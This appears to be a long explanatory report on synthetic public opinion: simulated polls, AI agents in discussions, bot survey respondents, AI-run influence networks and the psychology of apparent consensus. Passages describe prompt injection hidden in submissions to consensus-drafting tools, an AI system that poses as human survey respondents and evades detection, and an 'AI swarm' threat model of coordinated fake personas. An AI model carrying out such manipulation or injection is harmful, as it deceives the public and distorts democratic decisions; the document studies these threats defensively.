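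The algebra is right, but it describes pre-training badly. In pre-training, the penalty depends on the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next, rather than on whether the model guessed wrong, and it becomes very large when that probability was tiny. Under the standard penalty (minus the natural logarithm of the probability), a model that correctly predicts a 60/40 split has an average penalty of 0.67, while one that predicts 95/5 for the same split averages 1.23. Learning to predict text therefore pushes a model towards the real proportions, or at least those in its training text.

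The hypothesis fits post-training better, since raters reward whole answers and may prefer the one that sounds most typical. All four models had been post-trained, and the study didn't test versions that hadn't. Liu and colleagues' experiment also supports this explanation, because post-trained models favoured the more common viewpoint more strongly than their training examples did. If post-training is the main cause, a developer could build a better survey simulator by training a model to reproduce proportions instead of choosing one good answer.

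### Where silicon samples are useful

A simulated survey can be useful even if it isn't accurate enough to publish. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) notes earlier findings that models can often predict the direction of an experiment's result but tend to overestimate its size. Knowing the direction may be enough to choose between two drafts of a leaflet. Researchers at Prolific, an online survey platform, tried to reproduce the answers of 996 Americans, in some versions by giving the model transcripts of interviews with them. They recommended simulation for exploratory work but not for measurement, according to Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can't replace human measurement, finds Prolific study*. Prolific supplies human participants, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

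So does Verasight, which sells surveys of real people. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* argues that models do much worse on new questions than on familiar ones, such as opinions of Donald Trump, which they may have learned from thousands of published polls. If so, silicon samples work best on questions that pollsters have already asked. Verasight's later *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* covers 14 races and reports a typical error in the winning margin of 8.3 points for synthetic data and 6.4 for polling averages. Fourteen races are too few to settle which method is more accurate, and the polling averages weren't especially good either.

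Combining simulated answers with real ones is more promising. Suppose a researcher interviews 500 people and has a model predict their answers. If the model predicts 59% support and the people report 52%, the researcher can subtract seven points from the support it predicts among everyone else. This works only if the 500 are a fair sample, and only for the question they answered. If the model can't predict individuals' answers better than chance, the combined estimate is no more accurate than one from the interviews alone.

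*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) reports a test of combining people's answers with model predictions. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, volunteers chose between pairs of policies from the two main candidates' programmes. Language models trained on some of these choices predicted others. Adding the predictions to a random sample of the volunteers gave a more accurate estimate of all the volunteers' preferences than the sample alone. The models also predicted individual choices better than a rule that assumed everyone supports their own side's policies.

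Using several companies' models is a less reliable remedy. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) compared the sentences that 18 models picked as important in 120 web documents with those that readers had highlighted for their own purposes. When each picked 14 sentences from a typical document, two readers shared about 4, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 shared nearly 9. Most other pairs of models overlapped less. Some of the overlap comes from a shared preference for certain positions in a text, but models still agreed more than readers did after correcting for this. The study measured sentence choice rather than opinion, but it gives reason to doubt that answers from five models represent five independent populations.

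Varied wording doesn't show how many people hold each view either. In *One Model Is Not a Crowd*, Tripto, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared generated comments with real ones on nearly 7,500 YouTube videos. Mixing models and assigning them different themes brought the comments closer to human variety but didn't fully match it. Even a perfect match would have shown only that the comments covered the right range of things to say.

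### Simulated discussions

A simulated discussion adds another source of error because the characters can influence one another. Political campaigns may soon use such discussions in place of focus groups. *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026) describes discussions that could involve thousands of synthetic voters. The best evidence on whether these groups agree too readily comes from a logic puzzle.

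*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) compares 100 real online discussions of the Wason selection task with AI simulations of them. In the task, people decide which cards to turn over to test a rule about letters and numbers. Only about 11% of participants had the right answer before the discussion. For each human group, Shao created a matching group of AI agents, gave each agent one participant's original answer, and let them talk. Shao then counted how often everyone in the human and AI groups agreed on a final answer.

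Of the 45 human groups in which everyone posted, 51.1% ended in full agreement. The matching AI groups did so 85.2% of the time when a DeepSeek model ran in ordinary chat mode, and 95.6% when it reasoned before answering. Across all 100 groups, the gap looks much larger, with 24% for people against 86% and 96% for the AI groups. But about a fifth of the people never posted, and one silent member with an old answer on record was enough to break a consensus. Shao adopted the fairer 45-group comparison only after seeing the results. A separate comparison, using the answers people actually submitted, gave almost the same gaps.

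The agents could agree and still be wrong. When Shao replaced the puzzle's letters and numbers with neutral words, so that the model wouldn't recognise it, the reasoning groups still agreed 98.7% of the time. 74% of all groups agreed on a wrong answer.

Agents seem to reach agreement differently in chat mode and reasoning mode. When Shao hid the agents' messages from one another, consensus in chat mode fell from 87% to 31%, so most of it came from the agents reading each other's messages. In reasoning mode, consensus fell only from 100% to 91%, which suggests that the agents were separately solving a familiar puzzle and reaching the same answer. Telling agents to stay in role reduced the excess agreement somewhat, but reminding them of their original answers on every turn did not reduce it further.

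It is unclear whether this applies to politics, where there is often no correct answer to converge on. Shao also replayed a classroom discussion about the ethics of using AI in hiring, and the agents' opinions changed less than the students' had. The discussion involved only 20 students in five groups, so this is weak evidence. Still, it means a campaign can't correct the results of a simulated focus group by assuming the agents always agree too much.

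### Simulated polls reported as real

In March 2026, Axios reported findings from a maternal health survey that Heartland Forward had commissioned from Aaru. According to FiftyPlusOne's *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"*, the release stated that 88% of Americans saw maternal mortality as a serious problem, and that only 43.6% understood that the US rate is higher than in comparable countries. The end of the release explained that all the respondents were computer programs, but the Axios article looked like coverage of any other poll. Tangermann's *Chat, Who's Gonna Win the Election?* recounts that Axios later added a note identifying Aaru as an AI simulation firm.

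The second figure is especially odd because a simulation can measure only how often a model plays someone who doesn't know a fact, while a survey can measure how many people know it.

A poll can also mix real and simulated respondents. Silver Bulletin's *AI polls are fake polls* reports that the Public Sentiment Institute added 114 AI agents to an online sample of 373 people, so nearly a quarter of the combined sample was artificial. Unlike the calibration methods, simply adding the agents counts each one as an independent person, which makes the sample look larger and therefore more precise even though nobody else has given an opinion.

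Fabricated polls can spread the same way, even when no simulation is involved. PBS's *What to know about the fake election poll numbers* describes a bogus poll from a company called Median, which Karen Bass's Los Angeles mayoral campaign shared in a post it later deleted. Neither that account nor the one about Wedgewood establishes that AI produced the numbers. A disclosed simulation differs from an invented poll, but readers can't tell them apart if the percentage is repeated without the disclosure.

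### AI respondents in real surveys

Language models can also distort surveys meant only for people. In 2025, Westwood, a researcher at Dartmouth, built an AI system that takes online surveys while posing as a human. *Just Be Human* (2026), a later study of how to detect AI respondents, reports that the system gives each invented respondent a background, remembers its earlier answers and imitates human behaviour on the page. OECD's *AI-Generated Survey Responses Undermine Public Opinion Polls in the US* (2025) summarises Westwood's warning that such responses can evade detection and could change the results of major election polls. Westwood's work shows that the attack is possible but does not measure how often it happens.

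A few false answers can reverse the result of a close poll. If 520 of 1,000 real respondents support a street closure, adding 41 false respondents who oppose it turns the majority into a minority. The false answers may come from someone who doesn't care about the closure. Many online surveys pay participants, and someone who uses AI to collect the payments will submit whatever answers the model tends to give.

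A survey's exposure to fraud by automated accounts depends on how it recruits people. In an opt-in survey, anyone can sign up. The Pew Research Center calculates that five automated accounts, each completing 200 surveys a day at one dollar per survey, could earn $30,000 a month. On Pew's own panel, where people are selected at random and allowed only one account each, the same fraud would earn about $22 a month. This removes most of the financial motive for fraud, but someone could still have a political motive.

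Screening people after they have signed up can make a poll less accurate. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) tested three methods, and one of them, matching respondents to voter records, had this effect because it removed genuine respondents. False answers would also undermine the calibration of silicon samples, since a researcher could end up correcting one model's answers with another's.

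### Tools that draft consensus statements

Some tools use a model to look for common ground among people's real opinions. The best known is the "Habermas Machine", named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Science* in 2024. Members of a group write their views on a question, and the system drafts a statement that it predicts the group will support. The members criticise the draft, and the system revises it. In experiments with 5,734 people in the UK, participants preferred these statements to ones written by human mediators, and their views often moved closer together.

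This is a much better basis for claiming agreement than a silicon sample, because the people it describes can reject the statement. But people can agree to a statement without having held that view beforehand. A compromise can win wide support by leaving out what people disagree about. If the discussion changed people's minds, their final answers show what this group came to accept, which may differ from what the wider public thinks.

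People who submit opinions can also manipulate these tools. A language model receives both its instructions and the submissions as text, so it may follow an instruction hidden in a submission. This is called prompt injection. In October 2026, Gudiño-Rosero reported tests of such attacks using data from a 2023 deliberation experiment in the UK. Hostile submissions could amplify some views, suppress others or redirect the consensus. How well they worked depended on the balance of opinion in the group and the style of argument.

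A single dishonest submission might make a model's summary misrepresent a whole group's views, whereas a dishonest voter with one ballot can change the total only by one. Gudiño-Rosero investigated a defence that combines detecting hidden instructions, converting submissions into structured records of opinion and training the model to resist manipulation. Asking participants to approve the final text is a simpler safeguard, but it is missing whenever an organisation uses a model to summarise thousands of comments, including those sent to official consultations, and never shows the commenters the summary.

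## How one operator can pass for many people online

One operator can make an opinion look widely held by inventing people who express it, each with a name and a photo. Before language models, operators had to either reuse the same messages, as with many of the fake net neutrality comments, or pay people to write different ones.

### From copied messages to invented people

Posing as many people online took a large staff when posts were written by hand. The Internet Research Agency (IRA) was a Russian organisation that posed as Americans on social media during the 2016 US election. At its height, it published almost 1,000 pieces of content a week across 470 pages, accounts and groups, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. With a team of 400, that is about two and a half pieces per person per week, though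 some were blog posts and memes, which take longer than a comment.

Copying a message takes less work than writing a new one, and a language model can now reword the copies. Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, tested whether rewording makes the messages more effective. They took messages that multiple accounts had posted word for word in two American disinformation campaigns, one about the 2020 election and the other about COVID-19, and had ChatGPT paraphrase them. The paraphrases' vocabulary was 44% more varied, and their meaning was almost the same.

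In an experiment with 1,200 people, those who read the paraphrased posts perceived more support for the campaign's main claim than a control group did. The copied posts had a smaller effect that could be due to chance. But the difference between the two kinds of post could also be due to chance (p = 0.49), so the experiment doesn't show that rewording creates a stronger impression of agreement. People were less willing to share the copied posts than the control posts, while there was no clear difference for the paraphrased ones. Neither kind significantly increased belief in the claims among participants as a whole.

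Varying the wording of posts is the simplest change a language model makes possible. If the model has a record of what an invented person has said, it can keep that person's job, home town and opinions consistent for months. It can also answer strangers who reply, which isn't possible with copied messages.

### A propaganda site before and after

DCWeekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet, provides the most direct evidence of how a language model changes an operator's output. It belonged to a Russian influence operation, which the BBC and researchers at Clemson University exposed in December 2023. The site copied other outlets' articles with little editing until September 2023, when it began using an OpenAI model to rewrite them. Some published articles still contained the model's notes, including a note that the text favoured Republicans and showed Democrats in a negative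 light.

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) analysed the 22,889 articles the site published between April and November 2023. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had in its busier period beforehand. Output had dropped in the last two months before the switch, so comparing with those months would have exaggerated the increase.

The researchers also report that the site covered a wider range of subjects. Their main measure, entropy, rose from 0.29 to 0.45. They calculate it for each article as −Σ p log p, where p is the share of the article that belongs to each topic, and then average the results. Entropy therefore measures how much a typical article mixes topics, so a site with a hundred articles, each on a different single topic, would score zero. The change in the site's sources is better evidence of wider coverage. Before the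 switch, the site relied on a few highly partisan outlets. Afterwards it could also use mainstream news and foreign-language state media, because the model translated the text and added the slant.

The extra output didn't make the articles less persuasive. Wack and colleagues showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the switch and ten after. Articles from both periods increased agreement with their main argument, and readers found the website equally credible whichever period's articles they read. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference could be due to chance.

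Wack and colleagues can't rule out that the operators changed something else at the same time. The study also doesn't show that the rewritten articles attracted readers. DCWeekly's best-known success was a false story that Ukraine's President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts, which tens of thousands of people repeated on social media, including members of the US Congress. The operators had carefully crafted that story, and the researchers think the rewritten news served mainly to make the site look genuine.

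### AI swarms

DCWeekly was a single outlet, whereas a false majority requires many accounts that seem unconnected. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a policy article in *Science*, warn that AI could soon run such accounts with little human help. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that meets five conditions:

- Each agent has a lasting identity and memory.
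- The agents pursue shared goals but vary their tone and content.
- They adapt in real time to people's responses and to signals from the platform.
- They need very little human oversight.
- They can work on more than one platform.

The article identifies five advances that matter for such swarms. Agents can coordinate with one another without waiting for central orders, so one operator could run thousands of personas. They can map a social network to find receptive communities, and imitate people well enough to fit in. They may test many versions of a message and spread whichever works best. Finally, they can stay active around the clock for years, gradually changing how a community talks.

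Schroeder and colleagues are especially concerned about synthetic consensus. A swarm could post the same opinion in groups that have little contact, such as a conservative forum and a progressive one, and "like" the posts that express it. Someone who sees the opinion in both places may conclude that it has support on both the left and the right. A crowd's average judgement can be better than an expert's, but only if its members judge independently, and a swarm's accounts do not.

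Much of this is projection. The article treats it as established that language models can write persuasive, tailored text and that deepfakes appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. It also cites research on AI agents that can remember, plan and communicate. But it says that whether democracy is harmed depends partly on how platforms rank and moderate posts, and it describes no operation that has met all five conditions. It mentions trends that could limit the damage, such as growing scepticism towards unverified content.

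### Operations found so far

Reports from AI companies and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, show what real operators have managed to do. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes an early case, in which a commercial service used Claude, Anthropic's model, to promote its clients' political views. The service used Claude both to write the content and to decide when each account should comment on, like or share real users' posts, based on the account's political persona. According to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025), the service ran more than 100 accounts and reached tens of thousands of real accounts. Anthropic thought the content resembled that of state-backed campaigns but hadn't confirmed a link.

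By 2026, AI was a normal part of this work. Every covert network in Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) used some form of generative AI, though sometimes only for profile photos. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes four. The table shows five networks from these reports.

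| Who ran it | Size | What AI did | Known audience | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An influence-for-hire operation in Israel | 1,259 Facebook and Instagram accounts | Wrote comments that made the network's main accounts look popular | About 248,000 Instagram followers and 32,500 Facebook page followers | Meta |
| A French advertising agency | About 70 fake news sites, 70 matching X accounts and more than 250 commenting accounts | Wrote or rewrote articles in about 20 languages | Little visible engagement | Anthropic |
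| A technology company in Istanbul, targeting Malaysia | About 1,000 X accounts and a fake news site | Helped build the software behind the accounts and rewrote news | No evidence of spread into real communities | Anthropic |
| People in several countries, including a for-hire operator in Pakistan | Six Facebook pages posing as Argentine news outlets, plus commenting accounts | Wrote articles and comments defending an alleged Russian cult leader | Typically fewer than ten reactions per Facebook post | OpenAI |
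| Operators in Russia, mainly targeting France | 24 Facebook and Instagram accounts and pages | Created people with matching photos, videos and biographies | About 200 page followers and 200 Instagram followers | Meta |

Several of these operators were businesses with no fixed politics. The French agency took different sides on its sites depending on who was paying, and sometimes rewrote one news story with opposite political slants for different audiences. A reader who noticed that two of the sites disagreed would have had even more reason to think they were independent.

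Other operators pose as ordinary people in a debate that already exists. OpenAI's *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (2026) describes accounts, probably in China, that used ChatGPT to criticise American data centres while posing as Americans from various backgrounds. OpenAI relies on data centres, so it has an interest in how the public sees critics of them. The fake accounts are not evidence of how many real Americans object to data centres.

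An operator can also fake public opinion with a poll. Meta found a Russian campaign that ran surveys with leading questions, then advertised the results as if they were trustworthy statistics. For its surveys in Moldova, the campaign used the name of a nonexistent research institute.

Some operations still employ many people. A ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked the model to edit reports on covert campaigns against critics of the Chinese government. OpenAI concluded from these reports that the campaigns involved at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. The user also asked for help planning a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister the same month. ChatGPT refused, but the campaign apparently went ahead without its help.

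These operations meet some of the conditions for a swarm. Many worked across platforms and varied their content, and a few had elaborate personas. The service in the 2025 case let Claude decide when accounts should act. But people still chose the clients, targets and messages, and none of these cases clearly shows accounts learning from the public's reactions and changing tactics without human direction. More may now be possible than these operations show, since none of those Anthropic describes used its most capable models.

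### How many people they reached

OpenAI and Anthropic rate influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 (content that stays within one community on one platform) to 6. Anthropic rated both the French and the Malaysian networks at 2, meaning they used several platforms but did not spread beyond their own accounts.

Higher ratings usually depended on access to established media. OpenAI put the Argentine campaign at the low end of 4 because some regional news sites had published its articles. Another Russian operation got the same rating for placing articles on African news sites, many under the name of "Dr Manuel Godsin", an academic who doesn't appear to exist. One of its Facebook pages had about 3,000 followers, and three others had almost none. In Anthropic's cases, most content drew little or no real engagement, and the widest audiences came through state media, including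 radio and television.

The clearest evidence that distribution matters more than the writing comes from a user linked to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. The user had ChatGPT write seven posts from a single prompt, and six X accounts each published one. The most popular post received more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least popular received 57 views on an account with 827 followers. OpenAI concludes that follower numbers probably made the difference. They may not explain all of it, since the larger account had about 725 times as many followers but received over 2,600 times as many views.

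Convincing personas don't guarantee an audience either. The Russian network with matching photos, videos and biographies spent about $6,400 on advertising and had at most 400 followers, which works out to at least $16 per follower. Another network in Meta's report, run from France and Spain and probably on behalf of Russians, had only 38 accounts and pages, but it spent about $21,400 on advertising and its Facebook pages had 184,200 followers. The comparison is rough because the two networks had different audiences, and people can follow a page without believing it.

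Some of the larger numbers are also unreliable. The Malaysian network's own software reported millions of views and likes for one official's account, but Anthropic couldn't verify those figures. The network existed partly to inflate them, and a company that sells influence has an incentive to exaggerate its results to clients.

These reports may also understate the problem. They cover only operations that somebody caught, and AI companies sometimes catch them before they have time to build an audience. A more successful operation might be harder to find. The companies also have an interest in showing that they stopped the campaigns early.

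Some operators don't need a large audience. If 30 people usually comment in a town's Facebook group, 40 invented residents could look like a majority without any of their posts spreading further. The Israeli network posted in local groups as part of an effort aimed at the New York mayoral campaign, although Meta doesn't report what effect this had. Harassment can frighten its target even if few other people see it. The Chinese user described a campaign that posted a fake obituary and photos of a gravestone for Jie Lijian, a dissident who was still alive.

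### The 2016 Twitter operation

The best evidence on whether a network of fake accounts changes opinions predates the wide use of language models. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users several times during the 2016 election campaign and recorded which posts could have appeared in their feeds.

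1% of the users accounted for 70% of potential exposure to the IRA's posts, and 10% accounted for 98%. People who called themselves strong Republicans had about nine times as much exposure as Democrats or independents, so the posts mostly reached people who probably supported Donald Trump already. Even in the last month of the campaign, the average user's feed contained about 4 IRA posts a day, compared with 35 from politicians and 106 from national news media.

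The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in people's political opinions, their view of how far apart the candidates were, or their votes. Schroeder and colleagues summarise this as no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. That slightly overstates the result, because the study didn't test turnout separately and only counted not voting as one possible change in its broadest measure of voting behaviour.

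The study also could not rule out small effects. One per cent of 1,496 is about 15 people, and the most heavily exposed users had a large influence on the results. For all but one of 18 measures of opinion and perceived polarisation, Eady and colleagues could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations. But the biased writing assistants in the 2023 experiment moved people by about that much, so the study could have missed an effect of similar size. On voting, the best estimate was a loss of 0.18 percentage points for Trump, with a 90% interval from a loss of 1.15 to a gain of 0.78. A change near either end of that range could decide the result in a very close state.

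The data were observational and covered only Twitter, so they can't establish cause or rule out effects elsewhere. The study also didn't measure indirect effects, such as a loss of trust in elections after the public learned about the Russian campaign.

Schroeder and colleagues argue that the 2016 operation shows the limits of human labour, which AI could relax. People cost money, take time to write, and can try only so many approaches. The researchers don't claim that these limits fully explain the operation's weak results, and they note that the IRA also wanted to spread uncertainty and distrust, which a study of votes and policy opinions would miss.

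Later operations support the argument about labour. DCWeekly more than doubled its output after adopting a model, and the French agency published at least 8,913 articles using a single Claude account. But neither case shows that more content brings more readers. In 2016, 1% of the Russian accounts supplied 89% of the IRA content in participants' feeds, so adding hundreds of ordinary fake accounts would probably have made little difference. Most of the exposure came from real users sharing the posts. The six Rybar-linked posts suggest that operators still depend on accounts with large followings.

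A true swarm might overcome this problem by joining communities, talking to people and gradually earning their trust. The operations found so far are a poor test of this, because many of their fake accounts spent their time commenting on the network's own posts. Anthropic found one operator who copied a real activist's account and used the copy to hold live conversations with the activist's contacts inside Iran. As with the persuasion trials, it is unclear how many people would talk at length with an invented person if nobody paid them to.

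## Why apparent agreement changes minds

A resident who believes that most neighbours oppose closing the main street to cars has two reasons to agree with them. The neighbours may know something, such as how ambulances would get through. Disagreeing may also lead to an awkward conversation or even end a friendship. Social proof can involve what psychologists call informational influence, which comes from what other people seem to know, or normative influence, which comes from wanting their approval.

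A fake majority works mostly through informational influence. Forty comments from forty apparent residents look like forty separate judgements, so a reader can reasonably give them weight. Normative influence works only if the reader cares what the group thinks and expects the group to notice disagreement. This is more likely in a town forum where people use their real names than in an anonymous comment section. A reader who doesn't know the residents are invented may still fear their disapproval.

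### Agreeing aloud and agreeing in private

In 1951, the psychologist Solomon Asch tested whether people would follow a majority that was plainly wrong. Participants compared the lengths of lines in a group whose other members were secretly working with Asch. In 12 of the 18 rounds, those members all gave the same wrong answer. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) reports that participants gave wrong answers 2.8% of the time against one opponent, 12.8% against two and 33.3% against three, and that larger majorities made no further difference. If online threads work the same way, an operator needs only a few accounts to put pressure on one person, although two-thirds of the answers given against three opponents were still correct.

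Asch's participants could see the right answer, so some of them probably went along without believing what they said. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) compared what people said with what they wrote privately. Its 165 participants judged moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. Some joined a video call with six actors, who all gave the same unpopular answers. Others heard those answers, with or without a short justification, from recordings of a robotic voice that they thought was an AI.

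The AI that gave reasons influenced people about as much as the six actors did, and the AI that gave only answers influenced them less. In the group with the actors, 56% of spoken answers differed from what the same person wrote down. With the AI, the figure was 2.6% when it gave reasons and 0.8% when it didn't. The human majority therefore changed what people said much more than what they thought. Venerina and colleagues conclude that the AI's reasons changed minds. That may be true, at least for a few minutes, but it is evidence for the power of arguments, which the actors didn't offer, rather than the power of a majority.

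### Why outnumbered people go quiet

Normative influence can also stop people from speaking at all. The political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann called this the spiral of silence. In her theory, people who think they are in the minority keep quiet for fear of isolation, and the apparent majority then dominates the discussion (summarised in Zhong, Fang and colleagues, 2025, *Spiral of Silence in Large Language Model Agents*).

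A fake majority could start this process, and deleting the fake accounts might not reverse it. Suppose 18 members of a town forum support the street closure and 12 oppose it. An operator adds 20 fake opponents, so supporters seem outnumbered 32 to 18. If a third of the supporters stop posting, 12 remain. When the moderators remove the fake accounts, the forum looks evenly split, although 60% of its real members support the closure.

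The one-third figure is made up, and the real one is hard to measure because nobody can count opinions that people didn't post. *Mapping the Spiral of Silence* (2025) surveys members of Reddit communities about topics they consider acceptable to discuss but may not feel comfortable giving their own opinion on. This separates self-censorship from ordinary rules about what belongs in a forum.

### One voice repeated

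To follow a majority, people first need an impression of what the majority thinks, and repetition can distort that impression. Weaver, Garcia and colleagues (2007), in *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity*, showed this in six experiments. In one, 177 students read comments from a supposed focus group of New Jersey homeowners about preserving open land. They then estimated what percentage of the state's homeowners supported the idea:

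| What the students read | Average estimate of support |
|---|---|
| One comment from one person | 56.9% |
| Three comments from one person | 66.0% |
| One comment from each of three people | 72.2% |

Weaver and colleagues report that, across their studies, one person repeating an opinion was on average 90% as influential as three people expressing it. That figure compares the raw estimates. In this experiment, a single comment produced an estimate of 56.9%, and one person repeating the opinion raised it about 60% as much as three people did.

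The students weren't simply confused about who had spoken. In another experiment, 305 people read an email from a member of a fictitious Belgian party. Some saw the email three times, as if the software had duplicated it. On average, they estimated support within the party at 44.2%, compared with 38.3% among people who saw it once. The difference remained when the researchers excluded everyone who hadn't noticed that the copies were identical.

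Weaver and colleagues attribute the effect to familiarity. An opinion that comes to mind easily feels like one that many people hold, because in ordinary life the opinions people hear often are usually ones that many others share. Consistent with this, students who had read the repeated comments recognised related words, such as "tree" and "nature", faster, and faster students gave higher estimates. But recognition speed accounted for only a small part of the effect.

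Repetition had no immediate effect when people already knew what the group thought. Reading one Republican's call for a more moderate abortion policy three times did not raise students' estimates of Republican support for it. But knowing the group's view may not protect people for long. Princeton students knew that most of their fellow students opposed adding professional schools, such as a law school. Reading one student's statement of support three times rather than once did not raise their estimates of overall support when they answered immediately, but it did when they first spent about five minutes on an unrelated article (4.37 against 3.55 on a 7-point scale). By then, they had presumably begun to forget why the opinion felt familiar.

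Changing people's estimate of what others think doesn't necessarily change their own view. Weaver and colleagues cite a 1981 experiment by Harkins and Petty in which three arguments from one person were no more persuasive than one. Dash and colleagues' paraphrased posts made a claim seem more popular without significantly increasing belief in it. Estimates of others' opinions can still matter a great deal to someone who acts for a group. When 60 students imagined advising a company on hiring a chief executive, one employee's repeated opinion influenced their recommendation as much as three employees' opinions did. Politicians and officials are in a similar position when they read mail from the public.

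### Many reports, one source

A claim can also seem well supported because many people repeat it after hearing it from the same source. In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) gave 240 people invented news articles about Japan's economy. Everyone read one pessimistic article. One group also read four optimistic articles that each cited a different expert, another read four that all cited the same expert, and a third read only one optimistic article.

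Participants then rated, from 0 to 100, how much they agreed that the economy would keep improving. Compared with the group that read a single optimistic article, ratings were 15 points higher with four experts and 13 points higher with one expert cited four times. The two-point difference could easily be chance. Most participants could identify the experts afterwards, so they hadn't just missed the repetition.

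Four journalists might each have checked the expert's credentials, which could justify the participants' response. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with essays supposedly written by students, who had no expertise. The increases were 12 and 11 points. Asking people to identify the sources before they gave their rating didn't remove the effect either. According to the journal's abstract for *The Illusion of Consensus*, the effect persisted even straight after people had said that independent sources were more believable. People did discount repetition when the claim concerned something a witness could see directly.

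Some of the increase may have come from repetition, since people who read four articles saw the same optimistic points four times. The finding is also less secure than its frequent citation suggests. FORRT's *The Illusion of Consensus*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the study, by Boyce and colleagues in 2023, which failed. Other experiments have found a small preference for independent sources, mainly when the materials made the independence obvious. It is probably safer to say that people discount shared sources too little than that they can't tell them from independent ones.

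### The effective number of voices

Statistics offers a way to calculate how much they should discount. Suppose n people each estimate the same quantity, such as the share of shoppers who arrive by car. Their errors all have the same variance, σ². If the errors are unrelated, the variance of the average estimate is σ²/n, so adding people makes the average steadily more reliable. If each pair of errors has a correlation of r, the variance of the average is:

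(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

The effective number of voices is the number of independent people whose average would be equally reliable. Dividing σ² by the expression above gives:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Correlation (r) | 100 voices are worth | 10,000 voices are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

However large the crowd, it can't count for more than 1/r independent voices, where r is the correlation between voices. With a correlation of 0.1, the first hundred voices are equivalent to about nine independent ones, and the next 9,900 add less than one more. A small amount of copying therefore matters more in a large crowd than in a small one, the opposite of what most people would guess.

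The correlation r is between people's errors, not their opinions. If 100 residents each count cars and all get roughly the right answer, they agree closely, but their remaining errors may be unrelated. If they all rely on the same mistaken article instead, r is close to 1. Real crowds fall in between because people share news sources and talk to one another. The formula also assumes that every voice is equally reliable and every pair equally correlated, so it is a rough guide rather than an exact measurement.

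When one operator invents all the accounts, as in an AI swarm, r is 1 and the accounts together count as one voice. Even that overstates their weight as evidence, because the operator may not believe the message.

How much evidence a set of matching opinions provides also depends on the question. The 500 chatbot-drafted letters to the council, for example, are 500 pieces of evidence about what the signatories want, but only one about what most residents want.

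### Whether published polls move voters

A properly conducted poll avoids the problem of copied voices by selecting people separately, then reports their views as a single number. Researchers have long debated whether that number changes how others vote. They call a shift towards the leading side the bandwagon effect and a shift towards the losing side the underdog effect.

In *The bandwagon effect in an online experiment with real political organisations* (2021), participants voted on how to divide $1,200 between politically active groups. Showing them polls raised the vote for the most popular option by 7% on average, at the expense of both the least popular options and those in the middle. The pattern held across several voting systems and issues. *How do opinion polls affect voters* (Dahlgaard, Hansen and colleagues) also found a bandwagon effect in a Danish survey experiment, strongest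 for parties that were gaining support.

If polls always drew people towards the majority view, each one would enlarge the majority that the next one reported. Arnesen (2018), in *The problem of feedback loops*, studied attitudes towards Syrian refugees and compulsory measles vaccination and concluded that the fear of such a feedback loop may be unwarranted. Voters in a real campaign also see many polls and often have firm loyalties, which should limit the influence of any one result.

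*Understanding How Polls Affect Voters* (2012), Rothschild's summary of another experiment, reports that people became more supportive of policies that others supported, mainly because they took that support as a sign that the policies were good. The wish to be accepted had a much smaller effect. This suggests that a fabricated poll could persuade even people who don't care about fitting in, if they believe the numbers.

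### Several AI agents against one person

Several AI agents can present the same opinion to one person. *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the number of agents matters when the arguments stay the same. The researchers told 93 participants to expect a discussion of self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five AI agents. A single agent made all the arguments, while larger groups divided the same arguments among themselves. The agents agreed with the participant on one topic and disagreed on the other.

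Participants moved 0.51 points towards the agents' view on a 6-point scale when three agents opposed them, but 0.16 points away when only one did. Five agents were not significantly more persuasive than one, perhaps because some people resented the pressure. Agents that shared the participant's view could make it more extreme, and five agents did so more than three.

Participants also reported more pressure to agree with a group of agents than with a single agent, although they did not rate the group's information as more influential. Only one person (3%) who faced a single agent mentioned feeling pressure, compared with 12% of those who faced three and 20% of those who faced five, one of whom compared the agents to a high school clique. Song and colleagues suggest that people see several agents as repeating one system's view, so their agreement adds social pressure without adding evidence.

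The study was small, and the number of agents made no clear difference in the discussions of self-driving cars. The significant result came from the video-game discussions and from the analysis of opposing agents across both topics. The questions about information also asked whether the agents' opinions had influenced the participant's decision, and being influenced could equally mean giving in to pressure.

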